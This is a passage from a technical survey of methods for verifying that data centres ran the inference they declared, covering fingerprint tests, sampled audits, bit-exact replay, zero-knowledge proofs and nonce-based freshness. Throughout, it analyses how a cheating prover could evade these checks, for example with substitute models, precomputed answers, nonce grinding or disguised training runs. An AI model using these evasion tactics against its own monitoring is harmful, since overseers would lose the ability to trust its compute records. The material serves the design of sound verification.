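Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. On honest runs with the same serving software, the prover's and the verifier's tokens matched at least 97% of the time, even on different chips. The other test, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead of tokens. The scores below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs from several hardware setups. A score of 0.5 is no better than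 guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Scores cover only detectors that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Deviation from the declared setup | Token test, 300 tokens | Token test, 10,000 tokens | Activation test, 2 tokens | Activation test, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
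| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |

The paper's headline figure for the token test, above 0.999 within 300 tokens for four-bit compression, comes from a measure that does not limit false alarms. An inspector who might accuse a state of cheating should prefer the stricter measure, which does. At one token every 30 milliseconds, the eight-second answer in the running example would have about 270 tokens. That is enough to detect a wrong seed and usually enough to detect four-bit weights, but detecting a compressed KV cache would take many answers. The small change in temperature went undetected at any length in these results. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all these deviations.

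A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the tokens are on average under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a cheating provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matches the expected value. Adjusting the temperature did not defeat the token test, because the seeded noise almost completely determines which token should be chosen.

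They also tried it on five commercial providers of Llama 3.1-8B in November 2025. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each, with the temperature set to zero to remove the noise and the need for a seed. Groq and SiliconFlow scored close to what would be expected at their advertised precision, and the other three diverged more. Two of those, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed check may therefore mean only that the two sides assumed different setups, so an agreement would have to specify the setup in detail.

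The method appeals to an inspector mainly because the prover needs to add little to its log. The later conference version of *DiFR* points out that shared seeds let a verifier check any logged request after the fact. However, the verifier needs the weights or a secure facility that holds them. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens for it.

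### DiFR: projected activations

Activation-DiFR compresses a token's activations into a few numbers. The prover multiplies the list of activations *a*, typically 4,096 numbers or more, by a random matrix *P* to get a short list *f* = *Pa* of perhaps 2, 8 or 32 numbers. The verifier uses the same matrix to compute *f̂* = *Pâ* from its own activations *â*, then measures the distance ‖*f* − *f̂*‖. Random projections of this sort approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, 1984), so if two sets of activations are far apart, their short versions are very likely to be far apart too.

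Activations reveal small deviations even when the tokens match, so a few tokens are enough. The prover can also save space by recording only some of the activations. Detecting a KV cache compressed to eight bits with a score of at least 0.999 took an average of 0.31 bytes per token for Llama 3.1-8B, against 0.63 with TOPLOC. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on Nvidia A100 chips and the verifier used H200s, it took 7.25 bytes per token, against 32 with TOPLOC.

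The activation test cannot detect a wrong seed or temperature, since neither affects the activations for a given text. More generally, Karvonen and colleagues note that a fingerprint of internal states shows only that the declared model produces those states when it processes the text, not that it wrote the text. A prover could have a much smaller model write the answer, then run the finished text through the declared model once and record a correct fingerprint.

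Karvonen and colleagues argue that this leaves little reason to cheat, because the prover has to run the correct model anyway. But they say that a single pass over finished text has three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token. A prover that generates the text with a small enough substitute model could therefore free much of the chip time it claims to have spent on inference. Running the token test as well makes this much harder, because the small model's tokens would too often differ from those the declared model and seed would produce. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests where the stakes are highest.

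### Later methods, and fingerprints of attention keys

Several newer methods are designed to reduce the work of checking or the amount of data the prover stores. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, object that TOPLOC exposes internal states and requires the verifier to have the weights and a powerful chip. Their prover commits to activations from across the model, encoded as polynomials in several variables, and combines the commitments in a tree with a single root. The verifier picks the layers that matter most for the output and checks short proofs about them without running the model. With LLaMA 2, this added 0.97% to inference time for the prover and 0.12% for the verifier. It was also up to 48% more robust against tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a verifier with its own chip. The proofs guarantee less than a rerun would, because they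 show that the opened values are the ones the prover committed to but, as Baser and colleagues acknowledge, not where those values came from.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces storage by keeping only the list of tokens with the highest logits, typically about 20 out of more than 100,000. The verifier computes its own logits and finds the smallest total change to them that would produce the same list. A tiny change suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a different computation.

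There is much less work on attention keys. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts activations from between layers into Merkle trees and checks them at unpredictable positions. It also describes TensorBlock, a system that samples the KV cache instead. A fixed rule selects the tokens and layers, and a checker recomputes part of the model's computation from a stored checkpoint.

Methods designed for activations should carry over to keys, because each layer computes its keys directly from the activations that enter it. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this step turns 8,192 numbers into 1,024. But the error rates for TOPLOC and DiFR were measured on activations, and the same thresholds may not suit keys. The server already holds the keys in memory while it writes an answer, so a verifier could ask for them on the spot. However, even the last layer's keys are computed before that layer's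 attention and everything after it, so a verifier cannot use them to detect a change to those final steps.

Some other methods for protecting KV caches can expose changes made after the operator protected the cache, but they do not test whether the declared model computed it. *KVMARK* (2026) adds a faint pattern to the cache and later tests whether the pattern is intact. *When Shuffling Fails* proposes encrypting the cache and attaching an authentication tag, and its software rejected the altered data in all 493,640 tampering tests.

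### A fingerprint has no date

A fingerprint depends on the weights, the text and, for the token test, the seed. If none of these has changed since 10:00, a fingerprint made then will still pass at 14:00:08.

Honest servers routinely reuse old results. Many requests begin with the same long instructions from the operator, and serving software often stores the keys and values for those instructions so that later requests can skip the computation. The proof in *Vosti* shows that these stored entries equal, bit for bit, what a new computation would give, so a verifier who compared them with a rerun could not tell whether the chips had computed them in the past eight seconds or hours earlier.

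## Opening random samples and recomputing them

A verifier would need a sizeable data centre of its own to rerun every request in a busy data centre's log. Rerunning a small random sample takes far less computing, and a false entry anywhere in the log still risks detection, because the prover committed to every entry before it could know which ones the verifier would choose.

### An audit, step by step

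An audit of the hour from 14:00 to 15:00, which includes the answer from 14:00:08, might go as follows.

1. The prover commits to every record of the hour and to the manifest, and the verifier notes when the last hash arrives.
2. The verifier picks entries at random and sends their numbers to the prover.
3. The prover opens those entries inside a protected facility. It supplies the requests, the answers, the stored activations, the secret random strings, the sibling hashes and the model's weights.
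4. The facility hashes this material and compares the hashes with the commitments. If they match, it runs the declared model on each request and compares the results with the record.
5. The facility sends the verifier a pass or a fail for each entry, and nothing else.

The prover must have committed to the weights beforehand, or it could choose any model that fit the record. Each pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit, so 3,000 verdicts could leak at most 375 bytes of secrets. Reporting the exact size of each error would leak more.

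*Trusting What You Cannot See* does the recomputation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. A TEE can also sign a statement of which program it is running. Large models do not fit in a TEE, so the paper's system, AFTUNE, checks one block of layers at a time. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, which make eight blocks of four, and the provider hashes the activations at the nine block boundaries for each request. The client picks a block, and the TEE loads only that block's weights and the activations that entered it, recomputes the activations that left it, and compares them with the provider's. Each block's output is the next block's input, so checking all eight would cover the whole model. The TEEs run on ordinary processors, so the AI chips can keep serving customers.

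The result is only as trustworthy as the TEE. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a TEE shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. A business customer may accept that, but two rival states probably would not. They would need something closer to the separate secure facility that Cankaya and colleagues propose, with computers that both sides had inspected.

### Why the choice has to wait

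If the prover knew at 13:00 which entries the verifier would open, it could compute those honestly and invent the rest. AFTUNE distinguishes two cases. In offline verification, the client chooses what to check only after all the commitments are in, so the provider has no basis for guessing. In online verification, the client starts checking while the work is still running. The provider can see when the TEE starts up, and may work out how often the client checks and which parts it favours. It can then cheat less, or cheat elsewhere. AFTUNE recommends offline verification where it is feasible, and otherwise advises the client to change its sampling strategy often and to sample uniformly if it wants to hide any preference.

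An inspector can audit a data centre that runs for years by treating each hour as a separate offline audit. Over the months, the prover may learn how many entries the inspector usually opens, but if the inspector draws new uniform random numbers for each audit, the prover learns nothing about which entries it will open next.

Some protocols save a round of messages by deriving the selection from a hash of the prover's own commitments. The prover can then preview the selection and, if it includes a false entry, change one of the secret random strings, compute a new root and check again. If 1% of the entries are false and the rule selects 300, the selection misses every false entry about one time in twenty, so the prover would need about twenty attempts, each requiring only a little hashing. Song's design takes 315 samples in this mode to allow for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. It takes 153 when the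 random seed comes from outside, but with a looser error target. An inspector who is already exchanging messages with the prover can supply the random numbers instead.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the entries is false and the verifier opens *n* of them at random. Each check misses the false entries with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of finding at least one is

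*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 checks, a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsified 1% of the log. If the prover falsified only 0.1%, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance.

| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 50% chance of detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

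The formula does not depend on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample, so large operators need to recompute only a small fraction of their work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of what such a model would need to process the two trillion or so tokens that the OpenRouter service relays each day. Three current server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but imitating a GPU's rounding on them would take at least ten times as many.

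The formula holds only if opening a false entry always exposes it. If the facility reruns only one of eight blocks, it will certainly catch a provider who ran a completely different model, but has only a one-in-eight chance of catching one who tampered with a single block. A cheater who knows the design will therefore tamper with as few blocks as possible.

Entries also differ in size, so a prover might hide a training run behind a few very large false entries, which a uniform sample would almost never hit. The verifier can prevent this by sampling entries in proportion to the chip time the prover claims for them. The forbidden training run in the earlier example took 17.5 hours, or 0.2% of a year. If the prover filled those hours with invented answers, about 1,500 random checks across the year's chip time would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one.

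Detection can deter cheating without being nearly certain. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught. If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating undetected, any detection probability above 10% gives cheating a negative expected payoff. The risk also accumulates, so a prover who cheats every month with a 10% chance of detection each time has a 72% chance of being caught within a year.

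This reasoning is weaker for a state that needs only one forbidden training run, because it may accept a 10% or even 50% risk of being caught. The false entries remain in the committed log, where later audits can still find them, but the state will already have the model.

### Replaying every bit

Because of rounding, a rerun seldom matches the record exactly. AFTUNE therefore accepts differences within a tolerance, which leaves room for cheating. In its tests of models in bf16, deliberate changes to the activations that were large enough to alter the model's output often fell within or near the range of differences produced by honest reruns. AFTUNE recommends at least 32-bit numbers for inference. It adds that a provider would rarely have time to work out such changes while a customer waits for an answer. That time limit does not apply to a prover who prepares its records in advance.

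Cankaya's paper shows that the tolerance is often unnecessary. In most inference software, the chip and the routine that the software chooses fully determine the order of additions. The choice of routine depends partly on how many requests the chip is processing together (the batch size). Anyone who recreates these conditions gets the same bits. The prover has to record five things:

- the type of chip;
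- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that the server used;
- how the prover divided the work among chips, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at every step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step. The verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed to reproduce the choice of tokens.

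Cankaya tested this with two widely used inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying either. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same prompt ten times on each of seven Nvidia products: two versions of the A100, two of the H100, and the A40, H200 and L40S. The ten runs on each product were bit-for-bit identical. Results also matched between the two A100s, and among the two H100s and the H200, but differed between chip generations.

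The exceptions to reproducibility came from routines that let parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these only in some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Switching to another routine made a compressed Qwen model reproducible again. The tests did not cover training, which uses more routines that add numbers this way.

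The verifier does not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it exactly matched results from Nvidia's CUTLASS library on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. In an attention block with 4,000 tokens on the A100, it predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers. The more common cuBLAS library was harder to imitate, because it chooses its routines by rules that Nvidia does not publish. For a 100-token text on the H100, the program got 37.9% of the numbers in one step wrong. Most frontier models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The program does not yet cover these, but Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

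With exact replay, a plain hash of one late activation is enough to check all the computation before it. Rounding can also reveal work the prover did not declare. If a prover reports a batch of 32 requests but runs 40, it can hide work in the extra eight, but the larger batch may change the last digits of the numbers computed for the declared requests. This signal is easily lost. Batch size made no difference to the result when the software read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Neither rerunning an answer on another type of chip nor making a quick single pass over the finished text revealed the batch size. DeepSeek's V4 models use routines designed to give the same result at any batch size, which makes replay easier but removes the signal. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines that preserve the signal.

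### Following one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues avoid rerunning the model at all. In their protocol, the prover commits to the weights in advance and to all the activations of each request. The verifier then sends a random number, which selects one neuron (a single activation) in the last layer. The prover opens that activation *a*ⱼ, the activations *a*ᵢ that feed into it, and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ between them. The verifier checks that

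*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

where φ is the function the network applies to each sum. Next, the random number selects one of the neurons that fed into *a*ⱼ, and the verifier repeats the check one layer further back, until it reaches the request itself. Checking scattered neurons would be less effective, because two similar models differ mainly in their later layers, and a neuron from an early layer would often pass.

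Committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The evidence for one path was about 3.4 megabytes, and the verifier checked it in about 12 milliseconds. The test also distinguished the model from its chat version, although their weights differ by only about 5%. The researchers tried to forge activations that would pass. A perfect forgery would score zero, but no attempt scored below 0.373 in 3.5 million path checks.

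The paper's security argument covers a prover who runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. It does not cover one who invents activations freely, which according to the paper could make the chance of detection very low for language models. If the prover falsifies a single neuron in a layer of *N*, one random path finds it with probability 1/*N*. Llama-2-7B has layers 4,096 neurons wide, so a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths, or about 42 gigabytes of evidence if no openings overlapped. The prover also reveals the opened weights and activations, so a prover with secret weights would still need a protected facility.

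### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole computation and could remove the need to show anyone the weights. For years, such proofs required too much computation to be practical. The 2024 system zkLLM needed about 803 seconds of GPU time to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. On the desktop computer used for the random-path test, it took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B.

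Proving became much faster in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 (*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model (*Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

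| Method | Model | Prover's extra time | Size of evidence | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random path | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable, 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds, in large batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

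Generating a proof with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary server. Proving every answer would therefore require many times more hardware, but the prover could commit to its log first and then prove only the entries the verifier selects. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours.

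Both systems require the prover to serve a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, and its answers differ from those of ordinary software. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. Sable's version chose the same token as the original model at 86.3% of positions and was somewhat worse at predicting text.

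Sable and FlashProve also have privacy gaps. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but whoever checks a proof needs the request and the answer. A customer already has both, but an inspector who is not allowed to read customers' messages would still need a protected facility or a proof that also hides the text.

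Song's *FlashProve-Next* is designed to work with unmodified inference software by proving random samples of the computation within a rounding tolerance. It is still at an early stage. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation without failing.

### The same answer a month earlier

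All these methods test whether a record is correct. If *W* stands for the weights, *x* for the request, *s* for the sampling settings and seed, and *c* for the chips and software, they test whether

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *s*, *c*)

where *y* is the recorded result. The date is not among the inputs, so every one of these checks would still pass if the prover had computed *y* a month earlier on the same type of chip with the same software. The record does contain one loose clue to its age, since nobody can have run a model before its training ended or used software before someone wrote it. For a model that has been in service for months, that clue is of little help.

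The verifier's random choice of entries shows only that the opening is recent, so it does not date the work either. The choice is as unpredictable as a fresh challenge, but the verifier sends it after the prover has committed, and it affects only which entries the prover opens.

Song states that a proof shows the prover has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. He argues that this is not a loophole, because recomputing a valid record afterwards takes at least as much compute as honest inference. That addresses the concern of a customer who might be served a cheaper model, but not that of an inspector enforcing a limit on training. A prover who does the full work at another time saves no compute, but still frees its chips during the hours the inspector is checking.

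Suppose the prover fills the log for the seventeen and a half hours of its training run with genuine answers to an accomplice's requests, which it computed a month earlier on chips it had logged as idle. Recomputation would confirm every one of these answers, so the share of entries it can show to be false, *p*, is zero. The chance of detection, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is then also zero, however many entries *n* the verifier opens.

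## Fresh challenges and the precomputation problem

The month-old answers pass every check because the prover knew the requests a month earlier. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova state the general problem as a short claim with a short proof. Suppose a protocol asks for a long computation on the hash of a message *m*:

*x* = H(*m*), *y* = Eval(*x*)

Whoever chooses *m* can compute *x* immediately and start work on *y*. The verifier receives the same bytes whether they publish *y* a minute or a year later, so it cannot tell from those bytes when the work began.

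Doing the work ahead of time in this way is called precomputation. Cryptographers allow for it when they define proofs of sequential work, in which a prover shows that it has carried out *N* steps one after another. Sur (2022), in *Single-Query Verifiable Proof-of-Sequential-Work*, gives the attacker two stages. In the first, before the input exists, the attacker may run any feasible computation and save the results. In the second, the attacker receives a random input and may use the saved results and many processors, but has time for fewer than *N* steps in a row. The protocol is secure if such an attacker almost never succeeds. The input must be random because an attacker who could guess it could finish the work in the first stage.

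### A computation with a minimum length

A verifiable delay function (VDF) consists of three algorithms. Setup chooses public parameters. Eval takes an input *x* and a number of steps *T*, and returns a result *y* with a proof π. Verify checks the result without repeating the steps.

A common construction, due to the cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski, uses repeated squaring, for example of numbers modulo a very large *M*. The prover squares *x*, squares the result, and continues for *T* rounds:

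*x* → *x*² → *x*⁴ → … → *y* = *x*^(2^*T*)

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot do later rounds in advance. For the proof, the prover hashes *x* and *y* to obtain a prime number ℓ, divides 2^*T* by ℓ to get a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, and sends π = *x*^*q*. The verifier computes *r*, which takes little work, and checks that

*y* = π^ℓ · *x*^*r*

This holds because 2^*T* = *q*ℓ + *r*. The check is quick because the exponents ℓ and *r* are small compared with 2^*T*. Anyone who knows how many elements the group has can reduce the exponent 2^*T* to a much smaller one and skip most of the squaring. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova therefore want anyone who deploys the scheme to explain why nobody involved in the setup could have retained that number.

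Their full set of timings on the Apple M4 computer, with ten trials at each setting, shows how the two costs grow:

| Steps (*T*) | Median time to evaluate | Median time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 milliseconds | 9.8 milliseconds |
| 3,981 | 42 milliseconds | 12.2 milliseconds |
| 158,489 | 1.14 seconds | 11.8 milliseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 7.02 seconds | 11.7 milliseconds |

Verification time barely changes as the number of steps grows. At a million steps, the machine managed about 142,000 steps a second.

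### From a random value to a dated answer

To prevent precomputation, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova combine a VDF with a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes random values at known times. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The beacon publishes a random value *r*, a session number and the release time *t*₀.
2. The claimant hashes *r* together with the session number, the message, the number of steps and the VDF's parameters. The result is the input *x*.
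3. The claimant evaluates the VDF on *x* and sends the result and proof to several witnesses.
4. Each witness adds a hash of what it received, and the arrival time *t*₁, to a public log.
5. The verifier checks the beacon's record and the witnesses' receipts, recomputes *x*, verifies the proof and applies a timing rule.

Nobody could have known *x* before *t*₀, so nobody could have started the VDF earlier. The timing rule is

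*t*₁ − *t*₀ + ε < *T*/ρ

where ρ is the highest number of steps per second that a modelled machine can perform, and ε allows for clock errors and network delay. A response passes only if it arrived sooner than the modelled machine could have produced it. If the M4 were the model and *T* were a million, a valid proof after five seconds would mean that something faster than the M4 had computed it. The rule suits someone who wants to demonstrate an unusually fast machine, though the proof does not show who owns that machine.

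An inspector needs a different rule, because an honest data centre does ordinary work at ordinary speed. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova do not develop this version, but it can be built from their components. The verifier keeps the fresh value and the witnessed receipt, sets a deadline that an honest prover can meet, and replaces the VDF with the workload itself. If the whole workload depends on *r*, all of it must have run between *t*₀ and *t*₁, however fast the prover is. Adding a VDF would show that some minimum time had passed, but the VDF could run on an ordinary processor and leave the AI chips free for other work. Replacing the VDF means losing its twelve-millisecond check, so the verifier has to rerun the workload or obtain a proof of it.

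The bracket is only as reliable as the records at each end. If the beacon leaks *r* to the prover a day early, the prover has an extra day to prepare, and the record will not show the leak. For the receipts, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova want witnesses with separate operators, clocks, network connections and signing keys, and a rule for how many of them must agree.

### Having the activations is not computing them

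If the prover hashes a nonce together with activations stored at 10:00, only the hash is recent, just as signing an old answer produces a new signature but not a new answer. A random projection has the same weakness. Suppose that in the activation test by Karvonen and colleagues, the verifier withholds the seed for the random matrix *P* until 14:00:00 and then asks for *f* = *Pa*, the short version of the activations *a*. The prover cannot have computed *f* earlier, but it can compute *f* from stored activations. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the last layer's activations for a 270-token answer take up only 4.4 megabytes. Projecting one token's 8,192 activations to 32 numbers takes about 262,000 multiplications, while running the model on that token takes about 70 billion. A prover that kept the activations can therefore respond with less than 1/250,000 of the computation needed to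 run the model again.

Cloud storage customers use similar challenges, called proofs of storage, to check that a server still has their files. *Keyword-Based Delegable Proofs of Storage* (Sengupta and Ruj, 2017) describes how the customer divides a file into segments, computes a tag for each and uploads everything. Later the customer names some segments at random, and the server has to combine them with their tags into a short proof. A valid proof shows that the server probably still has the file. A fresh projection likewise shows that the activations were available after the challenge. That would help an inspector who wanted to know what a chip's memory held at that moment, but it does not show when the model computed the activations.

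Baker and colleagues set two conditions for believing a declared workload. Running the workload must produce the claimed results, and it must be infeasible to produce a declaration that passes this test without running the workload. The stored activations meet both conditions because the prover did run the model on that request. But the prover ran it at 10:00, and neither condition covers when the workload ran, so an inspector who cares about time also needs to require freshness.

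### Where the nonce has to enter the model

The nonce must enter the model's computation to show when the model ran. The simplest way is to add it to the prompt as random text. Eight tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 carry about 140 bits of randomness, too many to guess, but only part of the computation depends on them.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation that mixes tokens. In standard language models, attention is causal, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A nonce in the prompt therefore never changes the keys of the tokens before it. It does change the keys of the tokens after it, but only from the second layer on, because first-layer keys depend only on their own token and position.

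A toy model with three tokens shows the effect. Each token starts as a single number. In each layer, a token's key is twice the number that enters the layer, and attention then adds to each number the average of all the numbers up to and including it. (Real attention uses a weighted average, and real layers do more.) With the inputs 2, 4 and 6, the first-layer keys are 4, 8 and 12. The averages are 2, 3 and 4, so the numbers that enter the second layer are 4, 7 and 10, and its keys are 8, 14 and 20. The other rows of the table replace one token with a nonce, and the keys that change are in bold.

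| Input | First-layer keys | Second-layer keys |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 (no nonce) | 4, 8, 12 | 8, 14, 20 |
| 8, 4, 6 (nonce first) | **16**, 8, 12 | **32**, **20**, **24** |
| 2, 10, 6 (nonce second) | 4, **20**, 12 | 8, **32**, **24** |
| 2, 4, 9 (nonce third) | 4, 8, **18** | 8, 14, **28** |

The prover can prepare the other two tokens' keys in both layers if the nonce comes last, but only their first-layer keys if it comes first. An inspector who asks for a fingerprint of later-layer keys should therefore put the nonce first.

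The property that permits this preparation also lets honest servers cache keys and values, as *Lexico* (2024) explains. Suppose an operator begins every prompt with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, and the model writes an answer of 270 tokens. If the nonce comes after the instructions, the prover can have processed 88% of the 2,270 tokens in advance. If it comes before them, almost all the tokens must be processed after the nonce arrives, but the server can no longer reuse the cached keys and values for the instructions. For a 70-billion-parameter model, reprocessing the instructions takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.3 seconds on an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations a second. A busy server would lose much of its capacity if it did this for every request.

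One possible compromise is to use two nonces. The first would go before the shared instructions, and the verifier would replace it every minute, so the server would have to rebuild that part of its cache each time. The second would go after the instructions and be different for each request. The cached part could then be no more than about a minute old, and the rest would be as recent as the request.

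### A seed for the answer

A nonce in the prompt makes the keys fresh, but the text may still be old. The prover could take an answer written at 10:00, put the nonce and the request in front of it, and compute the correct keys in a single quick pass over the whole text.

The choice of tokens therefore has to depend on the challenge too. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which the client signs a request that fixes the sampling seed, model, software and chip type. If the verifier chooses the seed and releases it at 14:00:00, nobody can know before then which of several likely tokens the random noise will select.

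An answer prepared with a different seed soon diverges from the correct one. The highest rate of token agreement that Karvonen and colleagues found between runs with different random numbers was 85%. If each token matched independently at that rate, a prepared answer would match for about six tokens on average before the first error, and all 270 tokens would match less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. In *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026) ran the small language model GPT-2 on the same prompts with different random numbers, and more than 99% of the pairs of runs differed after five tokens.

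The seed has no effect on how the model processes the prompt, so used alone it leaves all of that work open to preparation. It also adds little when the model is nearly certain of its next token. The probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*ℓ*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*ℓ*ⱼ/*T*)

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the token's logit and *T* is now the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits of 5.0 and 4.6. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the likelier one 60% of the time. At 0.1 it does so 98% of the time, and at zero always, whatever the seed. If a customer asks the model to copy out a document, the answer is predictable at almost any temperature.

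A prover can also use a prepared answer legitimately, as a draft. The model checks many draft tokens in one pass, keeps those that the new seed would have produced, and generates the rest. The final text is exactly what the declared model and seed should produce. Song accepts this as ordinary speculative sampling, as long as every final token follows the sampling rule. The time bracket is still correct because the pass happened after the challenge, but the prover may have finished early and used the spare time for something else.

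In Song's design, the client supplies a nonce of at least 128 bits, the server adds one of 256 bits, and both seed the random noise. The server's nonce stops clients from probing the model by sending the same nonce repeatedly. Song does not try to stop a provider from testing many nonces of its own and keeping one that gives the output it wants, which would weaken the dating of short answers. If a prepared answer has 20 tokens and each has an 85% chance of matching, about one nonce in 26 will reproduce it. When the prompt contains no fresh text, the provider can store the logits and test each nonce with very little computation. Making the provider commit to its nonce before it sees the verifier's would prevent this search.

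### Randomness inside the arithmetic

Wong and colleagues want blockchain miners to answer customers' requests instead of solving hash puzzles. Their system would be unfair if some miners could prepare answers in advance, so they define a property called computational independence. A model has this property if, once the randomness is drawn, no saved work lets anyone produce the correct output in substantially fewer sequential steps than an honest run needs, even if that work includes earlier runs on the same request with different randomness.

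They observe that language models do not obviously have this property, because the first steps on a known prompt are predictable. Their remedy is to add a little noise, generated from the fresh seed, to the list of numbers for every prompt token:

*ẽ*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ represents the token, *p*ᵢ its position and *η*ᵢ the noise. The noise changes every key in the prompt, including those in the first layer, so the challenge covers the whole prompt. It also stops the server from reusing stored instructions.

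The noise hardly affected GPT-2's performance. At the lowest level Wong and colleagues tried, 5% of the typical spread of the embedding values, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) went from 44.80 to 44.79. Even with eight times as much noise, perplexity rose by no more than 1.31%, and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests never fell by more than 0.67 percentage points. They also compared the activations from pairs of runs on the same prompt. At the lowest noise level, every pair differed by at least 0.002 in at least one activation value at every layer. They call this limited evidence against the direct reuse of stored activations and say it does not establish computational independence.

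A verifier who allows for rounding may also miss a difference of 0.002. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a tolerant check might accept old activations from a run with different noise. A text nonce could have the same weakness if it barely affected the model's activations. The exact replay that Cankaya demonstrated would help, because stale values would fail even if they were very close to the right ones.

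Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, put the randomness into the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B* of size *n* × *n*, the prover does the following:

1. It derives two noise matrices, *E* and *F*, from the fresh seed and the matrices *A* and *B*.
2. It computes (*A* + *E*)(*B* + *F*) in small blocks of size *r* × *r*, and hashes the intermediate results.
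3. It subtracts *AF* + *E*(*B* + *F*), which leaves the wanted product *AB*.

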